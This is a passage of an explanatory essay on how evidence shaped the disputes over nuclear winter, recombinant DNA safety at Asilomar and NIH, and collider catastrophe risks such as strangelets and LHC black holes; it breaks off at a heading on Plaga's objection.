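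Mills and colleagues assumed, based on laboratory work and observations of wildfires, that rain would remove 20% of the soot as it rose. In their simulation, they placed the remaining 80% at altitudes of 9 to 13.5 km, which is a few kilometres below the stratosphere over India and Pakistan. Within a couple of weeks, 60–70% of that soot, about half of what the fires had emitted, reached the stratosphere.

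According to Bean, the 6% is a simulation result, the share of soot that rose above 12 km in typical Los Alamos runs. The team designed one run to overestimate the soot, and it produced the 3.7 million tonnes. Bean puts the share in that run at about 25%, which would reduce the gap from thirteenfold to about threefold. The paper's abstract gives no percentage.

Water may explain much of the remaining gap. Smoke carries moist air upward, and as the air cools, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which makes the plume rise faster, as in a thundercloud. The Los Alamos team had simulated dry air. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps simulated both dry and humid air in their 2022 paper, *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*. The dry plumes stopped in the lower atmosphere, while plumes in reasonably humid air reached the stratosphere. Tarshish and Romps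 concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations to study how firestorms lift smoke.

This is the most damaging criticism of the Los Alamos result, but it does not establish the 80% figure. The Los Alamos team had already pointed out that condensing water also makes rain, which might remove more than a fifth of the soot. The criticism also applies only if there is a firestorm or something close to one.

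### What wildfire smoke can show

Large forest fires are the best available *natural analogue*, an event in nature similar enough to the feared one to show what would happen. Some create their own thunderclouds, which carry smoke into the stratosphere. After the 2017 fires in British Columbia, observers tracked the smoke as it rose further in the sunlight, just as nuclear winter models assume. Robock's group cites this in support of its theory, while the Los Alamos paper cites large forest fires as evidence that significant cooling is very unlikely.

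Each side has a point, because the wildfires provide evidence about several steps in the nuclear winter theory. They confirm that sunlight can lift smoke, but Bean notes that the Canadian smoke stayed in the stratosphere for about eight months, 40% less time than a model by Toon, Robock and others had predicted. Wildfire smoke, however, is mostly organic matter with a little soot, while smoke from burning cities may be blacker.

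The Australian fires of 2019–20 were larger. Using published estimates, Bean calculates that they produced at least 1.3 million tonnes of soot, of which at most about 2% reached the stratosphere, and he compares this with the 80% figure. The comparison is weak because a bushfire advances as a narrow front and its thin plume mixes with the surrounding air, whereas a firestorm heats several square kilometres at once. Still, the Australian figure makes it hard to believe that 80% of the soot would reach the stratosphere from any city fire that did not become a firestorm.

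Burned cities would be a closer match. Robock looked for cooling after the bombing of Japanese cities in 1945 and found no clear evidence, which he put down to poor data. Volcanic eruptions provide evidence for the later links in the chain, since they have cooled the whole world and ruined harvests. But they throw up sulphur compounds, which mostly reflect sunlight and do not heat up and rise as soot does.

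### Why the evidence has not decided it

Testing nuclear winter directly would mean burning cities, so the full question is what Weinberg called trans-scientific, meaning that science can pose it but cannot answer it. Researchers could not run Fisher's randomized experiment on smoking either, but they settled that question by studying millions of smokers. For nuclear winter, they must estimate each step from war to cooling separately and multiply the results, which compounds the errors.

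An estimate of the soot multiplies five quantities: the number of cities hit, the area burned in each, the fuel per unit of area, the soot per tonne of fuel and the share that rises. Suppose each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all five are twice too high, the total is 32 times too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. With a best estimate of 5 million tonnes, the true figure could then easily be 1 million, which would hardly disturb the climate, or 24 million, which would be a disaster. Multiplying the estimates widens the range, whereas combining the three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity narrowed it, because each estimated the same number.

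Bean argues that most of the errors in the standard calculation for a war between the United States and Russia exaggerate the lasting soot. He thinks the calculation includes 1.5 times too many warheads. He attributes a further factor of 2 to using targets chosen for how well they burn, and another 2 to treating Hiroshima as typical, although Nagasaki burned over only a quarter of the area. After also correcting for modern buildings, larger bombs and the height of the smoke, he concludes that the calculation overstates the soot by a factor of 48 to 468.

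Some of these corrections are reasonable, since many warheads would hit missile silos and several might hit the same target. The correction for larger bombs is doubtful because it is based mainly on how blast spreads, while the area ignited by a bomb's heat grows almost in proportion to its power in clear air. The correction for height is the largest, a factor of 4 to 13, and depends on the Los Alamos result. Without it, the other corrections still reduce the soot by a factor of 12 to 36. That would leave 5 to 15 million of the 180 million tonnes that Toon and his colleagues had calculated, at least as much as in the studies of a hundred bombs on India and Pakistan. So even a reader who accepts most of Bean's case has reason to worry about harvests after a large war.

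Few people have studied nuclear winter, and Turco, Toon or Robock wrote or co-wrote most of the best-known papers. Teams in Switzerland and Sweden have confirmed the cooling with other climate models, but Scouras and colleagues note that many studies take their amount of smoke from earlier work. Agreement among those studies is therefore good evidence of how the climate would respond to that much smoke, but almost no evidence of how much smoke a nuclear war would produce.

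Funding for nuclear winter research has changed with politics. In the 1980s the Pentagon's nuclear agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation paid for research. After the Cold War a large nuclear war seemed unlikely, and the dispute nearly ended because people lost interest, though nothing had been resolved. When it revived, much of the support came from foundations and groups that favour disarmament, while the US nuclear weapons agency paid for the work at Los Alamos and Livermore. Robock's group says it has been unable to get money from the Departments of Energy, Defense or Homeland Security to study the remaining questions, which include how much fuel cities contain and how high the smoke would rise.

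Each side has also had reasons to prefer its answer. Sagan wanted to cut the world's arsenals below the 500 to 2,000 warheads that he thought could cause a nuclear winter, and his opponents accused him of using science as propaganda. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that includes the option of striking first, and that nuclear winter undermines this strategy because the attacker's own harvests would fail. These interests can explain why the sides distrust each other's assumptions, but they are not evidence of how much fuel there is in a city like Karachi. The results also divide less neatly by employer than Ross suggests. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found lasting cooling when enough fuel burned, and Robock's group counts that study as support.

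### The 2025 assessment and the UN panel

Congress ordered a new review in the defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) sets out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommends that researchers stop assuming that countries would fire all their weapons. The committee did no modelling of its own, did not estimate the cooling from any of the scenarios, and did not say whether Los Alamos or its critics were closer to the truth.

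The National Academies committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires and emissions that would alter it, or about how ecosystems and people would respond. Researchers have poor data on what modern cities contain and how rubble burns, and their fire models often cannot predict how high the smoke will rise. They have studied the effects of gradual warming on harvests far more than those of sudden cooling. The committee asked US agencies to organise comparisons in which different teams run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do routinely. It did not rank its many recommendations.

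Ross called the report comprehensive but circumspect, and he wanted the laboratories to work with university scientists on experiments that both would accept. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, had presented the laboratory's view to the committee in September 2023, urging researchers to be "very even handed" and mentioning the implications for national security. Ross objected that preferring moderate estimates regardless of the evidence is itself a bias.

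Toon welcomed the call for research but said in October 2026 that no federal agency had started a programme. He suggested using satellites, which can now record the type and volume of buildings across the world, to improve the estimates of fuel. He also suggested measuring the smoke from burning buildings, which nobody has done, and using aircraft to collect more data on how wildfire smoke rises. Scientists know how to do this work without a nuclear explosion, and a good part of the dispute remains open because it has not been done.

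*A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on simulations that Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented in May. In these simulations, a small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. Soot causes much of that damage by heating the stratosphere, so this result also depends on how much soot gets there.

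The United Nations has begun its first broad study of the subject since 1988. The General Assembly voted for it in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. Dubey is one of the panel's 21 members, so at least one scientist from Los Alamos will have to discuss the evidence with people outside the laboratories. Another member, Tomonaga, told reporters at the start that he hoped to show through science that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press, in *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. That claim is much stronger than the published studies support, and sceptics may take it as a sign that some members had already made up their minds. The panel was still at work in November 2026 and is due to report in 2027.

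## Did evidence of safety end the recombinant DNA dispute?

Unlike scientists studying nuclear winter, the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s could test some of their fears directly. They could build a suspect organism in a sealed laboratory, give it to mice and see whether the mice became infected. A team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this, but its results came out in 1979, just after NIH had relaxed its safety rules.

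To make recombinant DNA, researchers join DNA from different organisms. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called *plasmids*, besides their main set of genes. Researchers cut a plasmid open with an enzyme and join a piece of DNA from another species, such as a frog, to the cut ends. They then put the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The added DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total, as the NIH official Bernard Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). Researchers can make many copies of a gene this way, and if the bacteria also make the gene's protein, they can be used to produce drugs such as insulin.

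Researchers usually inserted the DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Biologists feared that new genes might make the bacteria resist antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. A laboratory worker might swallow the bacteria and pass them on.

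### From a halted experiment to a set of rules

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz told a summer course that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and called Berg. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg at first saw no real danger. But he could not be certain that his staff were safe, and he shelved the experiment.

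Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because early polio vaccine had contained the virus and several million people had received contaminated doses. Experts who met in January 1973 saw no sign of unusual cancers among them, though a fuller study was still needed. Around the same time, Berg tested the blood of his laboratory's members and found antibodies to SV40 in all of them. None had fallen ill, but the virus had clearly been getting out of the test tubes. Many of the new researchers were biochemists who had never learned to handle germs.

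That year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how easily *E. coli* would copy recombinant plasmids. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

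About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH in the years that followed, reconstructs the meeting from the tapes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that courts and government agencies might step in, which made them keener to reach their own agreement. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and by noon the next day all but four or five people had voted for it. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The statement allowed most work to resume with safeguards but kept some experiments off limits.

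The safeguards, which biologists call *containment*, were of two kinds. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, P2 added safety cabinets for some tasks, P3 kept the air flowing inward, and at P4 people worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that would die if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, required K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. EK2 required a weakened K-12 of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 strains also had to pass feeding tests in animals.

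NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in mid-1976, setting both levels for each type of experiment. It had very little evidence to base them on. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) records a debate in which a speaker quoted NIH's admission in the guidelines that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on" but not known without data. The rules also made the data harder to get, because NIH had banned the experiments most likely to reveal a danger or confined them to a few expensive laboratories.

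### Could the bacteria survive, and could they infect anything?

The first useful evidence concerned K-12. At Asilomar two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. When volunteers swallowed the strain, it disappeared from their bodies within about a week. Roy Curtiss, one of the most cautious Americans, had responded to Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions. He then spent much of the next two years building a weakened K-12. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he now thought experiments with K-12 posed essentially no danger to the public.

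In June 1977 NIH brought specialists in infectious disease to a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. A bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic, including the ability to cling to the gut and to compete with the bacteria already there. K-12 had lost several of these traits, and one extra gene would not restore them all.

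This was a strong argument, but most of it was not new. Fredrickson points out that a working group at Asilomar had already made "similar deductions", which the other participants had no time to absorb. When Anderson asked that group's members which of them had handled germs capable of causing epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. By 1977 NIH was consulting people who had that experience, so some of the change in expert opinion came from asking different experts.

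In 1977, researchers made another reassuring discovery. Animal genes contain stretches of DNA, now called *introns*, that a cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before it can make the protein. Bacteria cannot do this cutting, so an animal gene that entered *E. coli* by chance would usually produce nothing useful or harmful. This weakened the case against "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert random fragments of an animal's DNA. The reassurance did not apply to bacterial toxin genes, which have no introns, or to genes that researchers had deliberately adapted to work in bacteria.

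Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH led the most direct test, using polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can give them tumours. Their team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, put these into weakened K-12, and fed or injected the live bacteria into mice. If the bacteria could release the virus, the mice would develop antibodies to it. Israel, Chan and colleagues reported in *Molecular cloning of polyoma virus DNA in Escherichia coli* (1979) that no mice developed antibodies. To check that the viral DNA still worked, they cut it out of the plasmids and injected it on its own, and it infected mice.

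A companion paper reported tests of phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Phages carrying one copy of the polyoma DNA were harmless, but some mice became infected after injections of phages carrying two copies joined end to end, an arrangement that can release a complete virus. Even these phages were far less infectious than polyoma itself. For this virus, at least, putting the DNA into bacteria made it safer to handle.

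Susan Wright, a historian of science and the best-known critic of how the dispute ended, found a transcript of the 1976 meeting that planned the test. According to a summary of her account in Grist, an environmental magazine, the virologists chose weakened bacteria because a bad result might bring more regulation, although some of them thought tougher bacteria would make a better scientific test. "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology," one said. The quotation is damaging, and the choice limits what the result can show. But the rules required researchers to use the weakened strain, K-12, so the test was relevant to what laboratories were doing, though much less relevant to what might happen if the DNA reached a hardier strain.

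Grist goes further and wrongly claims that the team never published its disturbing results in a major journal. *Science* published at least the mouse experiments, including the infections. The Grist article also reports that some test animals developed tumours. In the published mouse papers, injected DNA and phages caused the infections, whereas a laboratory worker would be more likely to swallow live bacteria.

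### Which came first, the results or the looser rules?

| Date | Evidence | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 1975 | Anderson and Smith report on K-12 | Moratorium ends and interim rules begin |
| Mid-1976 | | NIH issues its guidelines |
| Spring 1977 | A plant virus grown in *E. coli* fails to infect plants | NIH's advisory committee drafts looser rules |
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop | |
| September 1977 | | NIH publishes the draft for comment |
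| 22 December 1978 | | NIH issues the looser rules |
| Early 1979 | Polyoma results in mice | |
| April to September 1979 | NIH proposes and adopts its first plan for assessing the risks | |
| 1979–1982 | More risk experiments | NIH revises the rules about every three months, mostly loosening them |

The plant result comes from *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977). Talbot gives the dates of the rules.

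This order of events counts against the view that experiments persuaded NIH to relax the rules. Officials probably knew some of the polyoma results by December 1978, since the papers came out only a few months later. But the committee had started drafting looser rules before the Falmouth workshop met, and NIH did not publish a programme for measuring the risks until after it had lowered the required containment for most experiments. Talbot writes only that risk experiments supplied part of the scientific support for the changes "over time", which is true of the later revisions.

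NIH relaxed the safeguards gradually. It exempted the experiments that seemed safest, lowered the requirements for others, and loosened the rules further as more laboratories gained experience. If the first changes had caused an accident, NIH could have reversed them.

### The participants' case

By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones (lines of identical bacteria carrying the same piece of foreign DNA) without any demonstrated harm. If each clone had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a noticeable outbreak, the probability of making a million clones without one would be only about 0.005%. If the chance per clone were 1 in 100 million, that probability would be 99%. The record is therefore excellent evidence against the fear that ordinary experiments would often produce dangerous germs, but it cannot rule out a very rare disaster. It is also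 weaker evidence about slow harms, such as a small rise in a common cancer, than about outbreaks.

At first, too, a clean record could have meant that containment was working. That explanation became less plausible as NIH relaxed the rules and companies began growing recombinant bacteria in large vats. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found early fears of escaping microbes largely ill-founded. The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* adds that the office did not consider the techniques "totally without risk" and still wanted strict controls on work with disease-causing organisms.

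Few participants regret the caution. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee had delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the main mistake was issuing rules in 1976 without a clear procedure for changing them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had co-written the first public warning in 1973, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly.

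### The critics' case

In her history *Molecular Politics*, Wright argues that too much uncertainty remained throughout the period for the evidence to require any particular policy. She explains the rules by who had power, and compares the United States with Britain, where the advisory group included trade unionists representing laboratory workers. From 1976 to 1978 the two countries' policies differed, although both had access to the same science. After 1978 both governments worried about falling behind in biotechnology, and their policies converged.

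The comparison shows that politics affected the timing and strictness of the rules. It is weaker evidence that politics produced the scientific agreement, because the two countries would also have converged if specialists in both had found the same results convincing.

Her more specific objection is that NIH and the press treated the Falmouth workshop as a general finding of safety. The participants agreed that K-12 could not become an epidemic germ, but not all of them thought it unlikely that K-12 could pass its plasmids to tougher bacteria in the gut. Her criticism is fair, since the agreement that Talbot reports covers only the first point.

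Critics, including Sheldon Krimsky in his 1982 history *Genetic Alchemy*, object to who took part at Asilomar and what they discussed. Berg chose the guests, most of whom wanted to use the technique. Curtiss himself told NIH in 1976 that people might see such scientists as having a vested interest in the rules. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss the social effects of genetic engineering, but did not.

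People without that interest did examine the question in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the work under NIH's guidelines with a few additions. So outsiders could reach much the same conclusion as the scientists, although the version of the rules they accepted was the strict one.

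Yi's research shows that money was also at stake. Cohen and Boyer both signed the 1974 letter asking for a moratorium. That November, while the moratorium was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg knew about the application before Asilomar and worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety, but most participants did not know about it. Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments and thought he deserved credit as an inventor, asked Cohen about the patent during the meeting. He recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it.

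Cohen said that he would not profit personally, and Stanford promised to require companies that licensed the patent to follow NIH's rules. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. In 1977 a rumour led the University of California to discover that a researcher in San Francisco had used a plasmid before NIH certified it. He worked in a laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene, and had mistaken approval for certification. Nobody was harmed, but the breach is a reason to doubt that the rules worked as smoothly as some participants remember.

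Commercial interest probably helped defeat the 16 recombinant DNA bills introduced in Congress in 1977. It doesn't explain as well why so many biologists stopped worrying. Cohen had voted against the Asilomar statement, so he favored fewer restrictions from the start, but Curtiss and Singer first advocated caution and later changed their minds.

### Tested fears and lapsed ones

*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) lists eleven possible hazards that scientists were discussing by 1973. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar list. The evidence varied widely from one hazard to another.

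| Fear | Evidence by about 1980 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K-12 becomes an epidemic germ | Volunteers who swallowed it, and long experience with gut infections | Tested and rejected |
| Bacteria spread a tumour virus | Polyoma experiments | Tested for one virus, mostly in weakened bacteria |
| K-12 passes dangerous genes to hardier bacteria | Some studies of plasmid transfer | Partly tested |
| Bacteria that make animal proteins provoke the immune system to attack the body | Mostly argument | Lapsed when no cases appeared |
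| New plant diseases | A few experiments, including the one with cauliflower mosaic virus | Barely tested |

The dispute over the central fear, that an ordinary experiment would turn a laboratory bacterium into a plague, ended in something close to sound argument closure. Several other fears died a natural death, in Beauchamp's sense, as researchers gained experience and stopped raising them. Grace notes that many of these fears became less alarming after the discovery that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature. Researchers who spliced genes were therefore doing something that already happened without them.

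The fear about toxins was never really refuted. Putting the gene for a deadly toxin into bacteria could be dangerous, and NIH still requires special approval for work with the most potent toxins.

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had told the opening session at Asilomar to leave out two other subjects, genetically engineering people and using the technique to make weapons. An essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Money and murder*, describes the participants as terrified of creating a disease by accident. Deliberate misuse was a separate danger, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to make weapons with the new methods. Baltimore later said that natural germs remained more promising as weapons than artificial ones. That may be right, but neither the feeding studies nor the polyoma experiments could show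 it, because they were designed to find out what would happen if a weakened organism escaped, not what someone could build deliberately.

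## How did physicists rule out a collider disaster before running the machine?

Biologists could test a suspect bacterium on mice, but nobody can run a trial first when an experiment is feared to destroy the Earth. Physicists have had to rely on calculation and on finding places where the same process has already happened in nature.

Physicists first faced the problem in the 1940s, when scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain such a reaction. They conceded a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their analysis convincing but notes that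 it contains no estimate of the risk. Yet Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, where this number came from. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

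### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. When readers of *Scientific American* asked about black holes, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make them. He also mentioned the possibility of a strangelet disaster, which he called "not plausible", but the press took it up, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

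Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. If such matter were more stable than ordinary nuclei, a negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet.

Brookhaven commissioned *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, in which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make one, and it would have to be negatively charged. They thought each condition unlikely. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that theory also suggested RHIC would produce strangelets less readily than earlier, less powerful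 accelerators, where dedicated searches had found none.

The reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei such as iron. Over the Moon's lifetime, these iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of those earlier accelerators. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If cosmic rays had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest on the Moon, the Moon would now be strange matter.

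But the match was imperfect, because RHIC would use gold at higher energies and very few cosmic rays are that heavy. A strangelet made on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up before it stopped. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Newly forming stars would sweep it up and then explode, so the observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often these collisions can produce such strangelets.

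The table gives the limits that the two groups calculated for ten years of RHIC. It also shows each limit multiplied by a world population of 6 billion, which is how Kent interprets them.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
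| Exploding stars, rapid disaster | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, disaster lasting up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Even these limits are weaker than they look. The Moon figures correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's lifetime. If the average is *n*, the Moon's chance of surviving is *e*⁻ⁿ, or 37% for *n* = 1. The Moon's survival is therefore only 2.7 times as likely if the risk is zero as it is if the risk is exactly at the limit. For a risk ten times higher, the ratio is about 22,000.

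### What risk would be acceptable?

Both groups at first presented their limits as reassuring in themselves. Dar and colleagues called theirs "safe and stringent" and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But at their limit of 2 in a billion per year, running for that long would cause one disaster on average. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

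Kent objected that nobody had asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He doubted that any government would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people, so a limit that allowed 120 expected deaths could not be enough by itself. He drew a comparison with British rules on radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²².

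Alvaro De Rújula, who helped derive the exploding-stars limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Other physicists suggested accepting a risk smaller than that of a giant asteroid impact, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He admitted that his own standard ignored the benefits of research, but noted that nobody had defended RHIC by arguing that its benefits outweighed a real risk.

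Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. They said they had relied on the physics all along. They also pointed out that the assumptions needed to evade their limits do not make strangelets any more likely to exist. One such assumption is that only gold nuclei at RHIC's energy or above make strangelets, which would make the Moon's survival irrelevant.

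Kent was right about the arithmetic, and he never claimed the risk was high. An upper limit only shows how large the risk could be, and all the evidence was consistent with a risk of zero. But the physicists' confidence came mainly from theoretical arguments they had not quantified, while the public had heard that the cosmic-ray evidence was enough.

### Would anyone be here to notice?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so even if cosmic rays destroyed most planets within a few million years, all observers would find that their own planet had survived. The Earth's survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it tells us almost nothing about how common such disasters are.

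They first answered by pointing to objects whose destruction people would have survived. The other planets in the solar system, planets around other stars, and many stars more than 10 billion years old have not collapsed into black holes or turned into strange matter.

This does not work for *vacuum decay*, in which a collision shifts empty space into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could detect it before it arrived. The Brookhaven review had put the chance of RHIC causing it below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. But that calculation also relied on the fact that we had survived.

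Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a given place less than once per 1.1 billion years on average. Assuming that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

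Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's late formation is usually no evidence of how often planets are destroyed. A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only once it exists, so a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4 billion years as one that formed early. This is correct except for vacuum decay, which could ruin a region before its planets formed. For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom could still rely on the survival of other planets and stars. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review, natural collisions are 10 times as likely as the collider to cause a disaster, not 1,000 times. That would raise the upper limit on the collider's risk to one in 10 billion per year.

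### Slow black holes

The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to start in 2008. Opponents went to court to stop it. In CERN's own review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun.

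According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make a black hole. But some newer theories add extra dimensions of space, which make gravity much stronger at very short distances. Tiny black holes might then appear, though physicists expected them to evaporate almost instantly through *Hawking radiation*, a quantum effect that makes black holes lose energy. Nearly all specialists believed in this effect, but nobody had observed it directly.

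If the black holes did not evaporate, the Earth's survival under cosmic rays could not show that all the black holes made at the LHC would be safe. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. An electrically neutral black hole made this way would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and fly out the other side. At the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a few of the black holes might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

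In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) first ruled out danger from charged black holes. Matter slows anything with an electric charge, so the Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun would stop the rest, yet both have survived for billions of years.

For neutral black holes, physicists needed evidence from something denser than the Earth. A white dwarf is the remnant of a star, with about the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth. It could stop most of the relevant black holes, and a black hole that stopped inside would consume the star much faster than it would consume the Earth. A neutron star is denser still. At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case, in which black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star.

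| Dimensions, including time | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Tens of thousands of years or less | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

These figures are for the simplest versions of the theories. More generally, growth depends on how far the stronger, extra-dimensional gravity reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see. The two ranges overlap, so if this gravity reached far enough to endanger the Earth, those white dwarfs would already be gone.

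Some white dwarfs have strong magnetic fields, which drain energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano therefore listed eight with weak fields, aged from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. They calculated that even if the most energetic cosmic rays were all iron nuclei, which would make far fewer black holes than single protons, a white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in 10 million years.

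For an LHC black hole to threaten the Earth, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Extra dimensions make gravity strong enough for the LHC to create black holes.
2. The black holes do not evaporate or decay, although quantum theory gives no reason for them to be stable.
3. They still lose their electric charge, although the known process for this depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation.
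4. The stronger gravity reaches beyond about 20 nanometres.
5. The calculations about white dwarfs are wrong, and usually those about neutron stars as well.

### Plaga's objection

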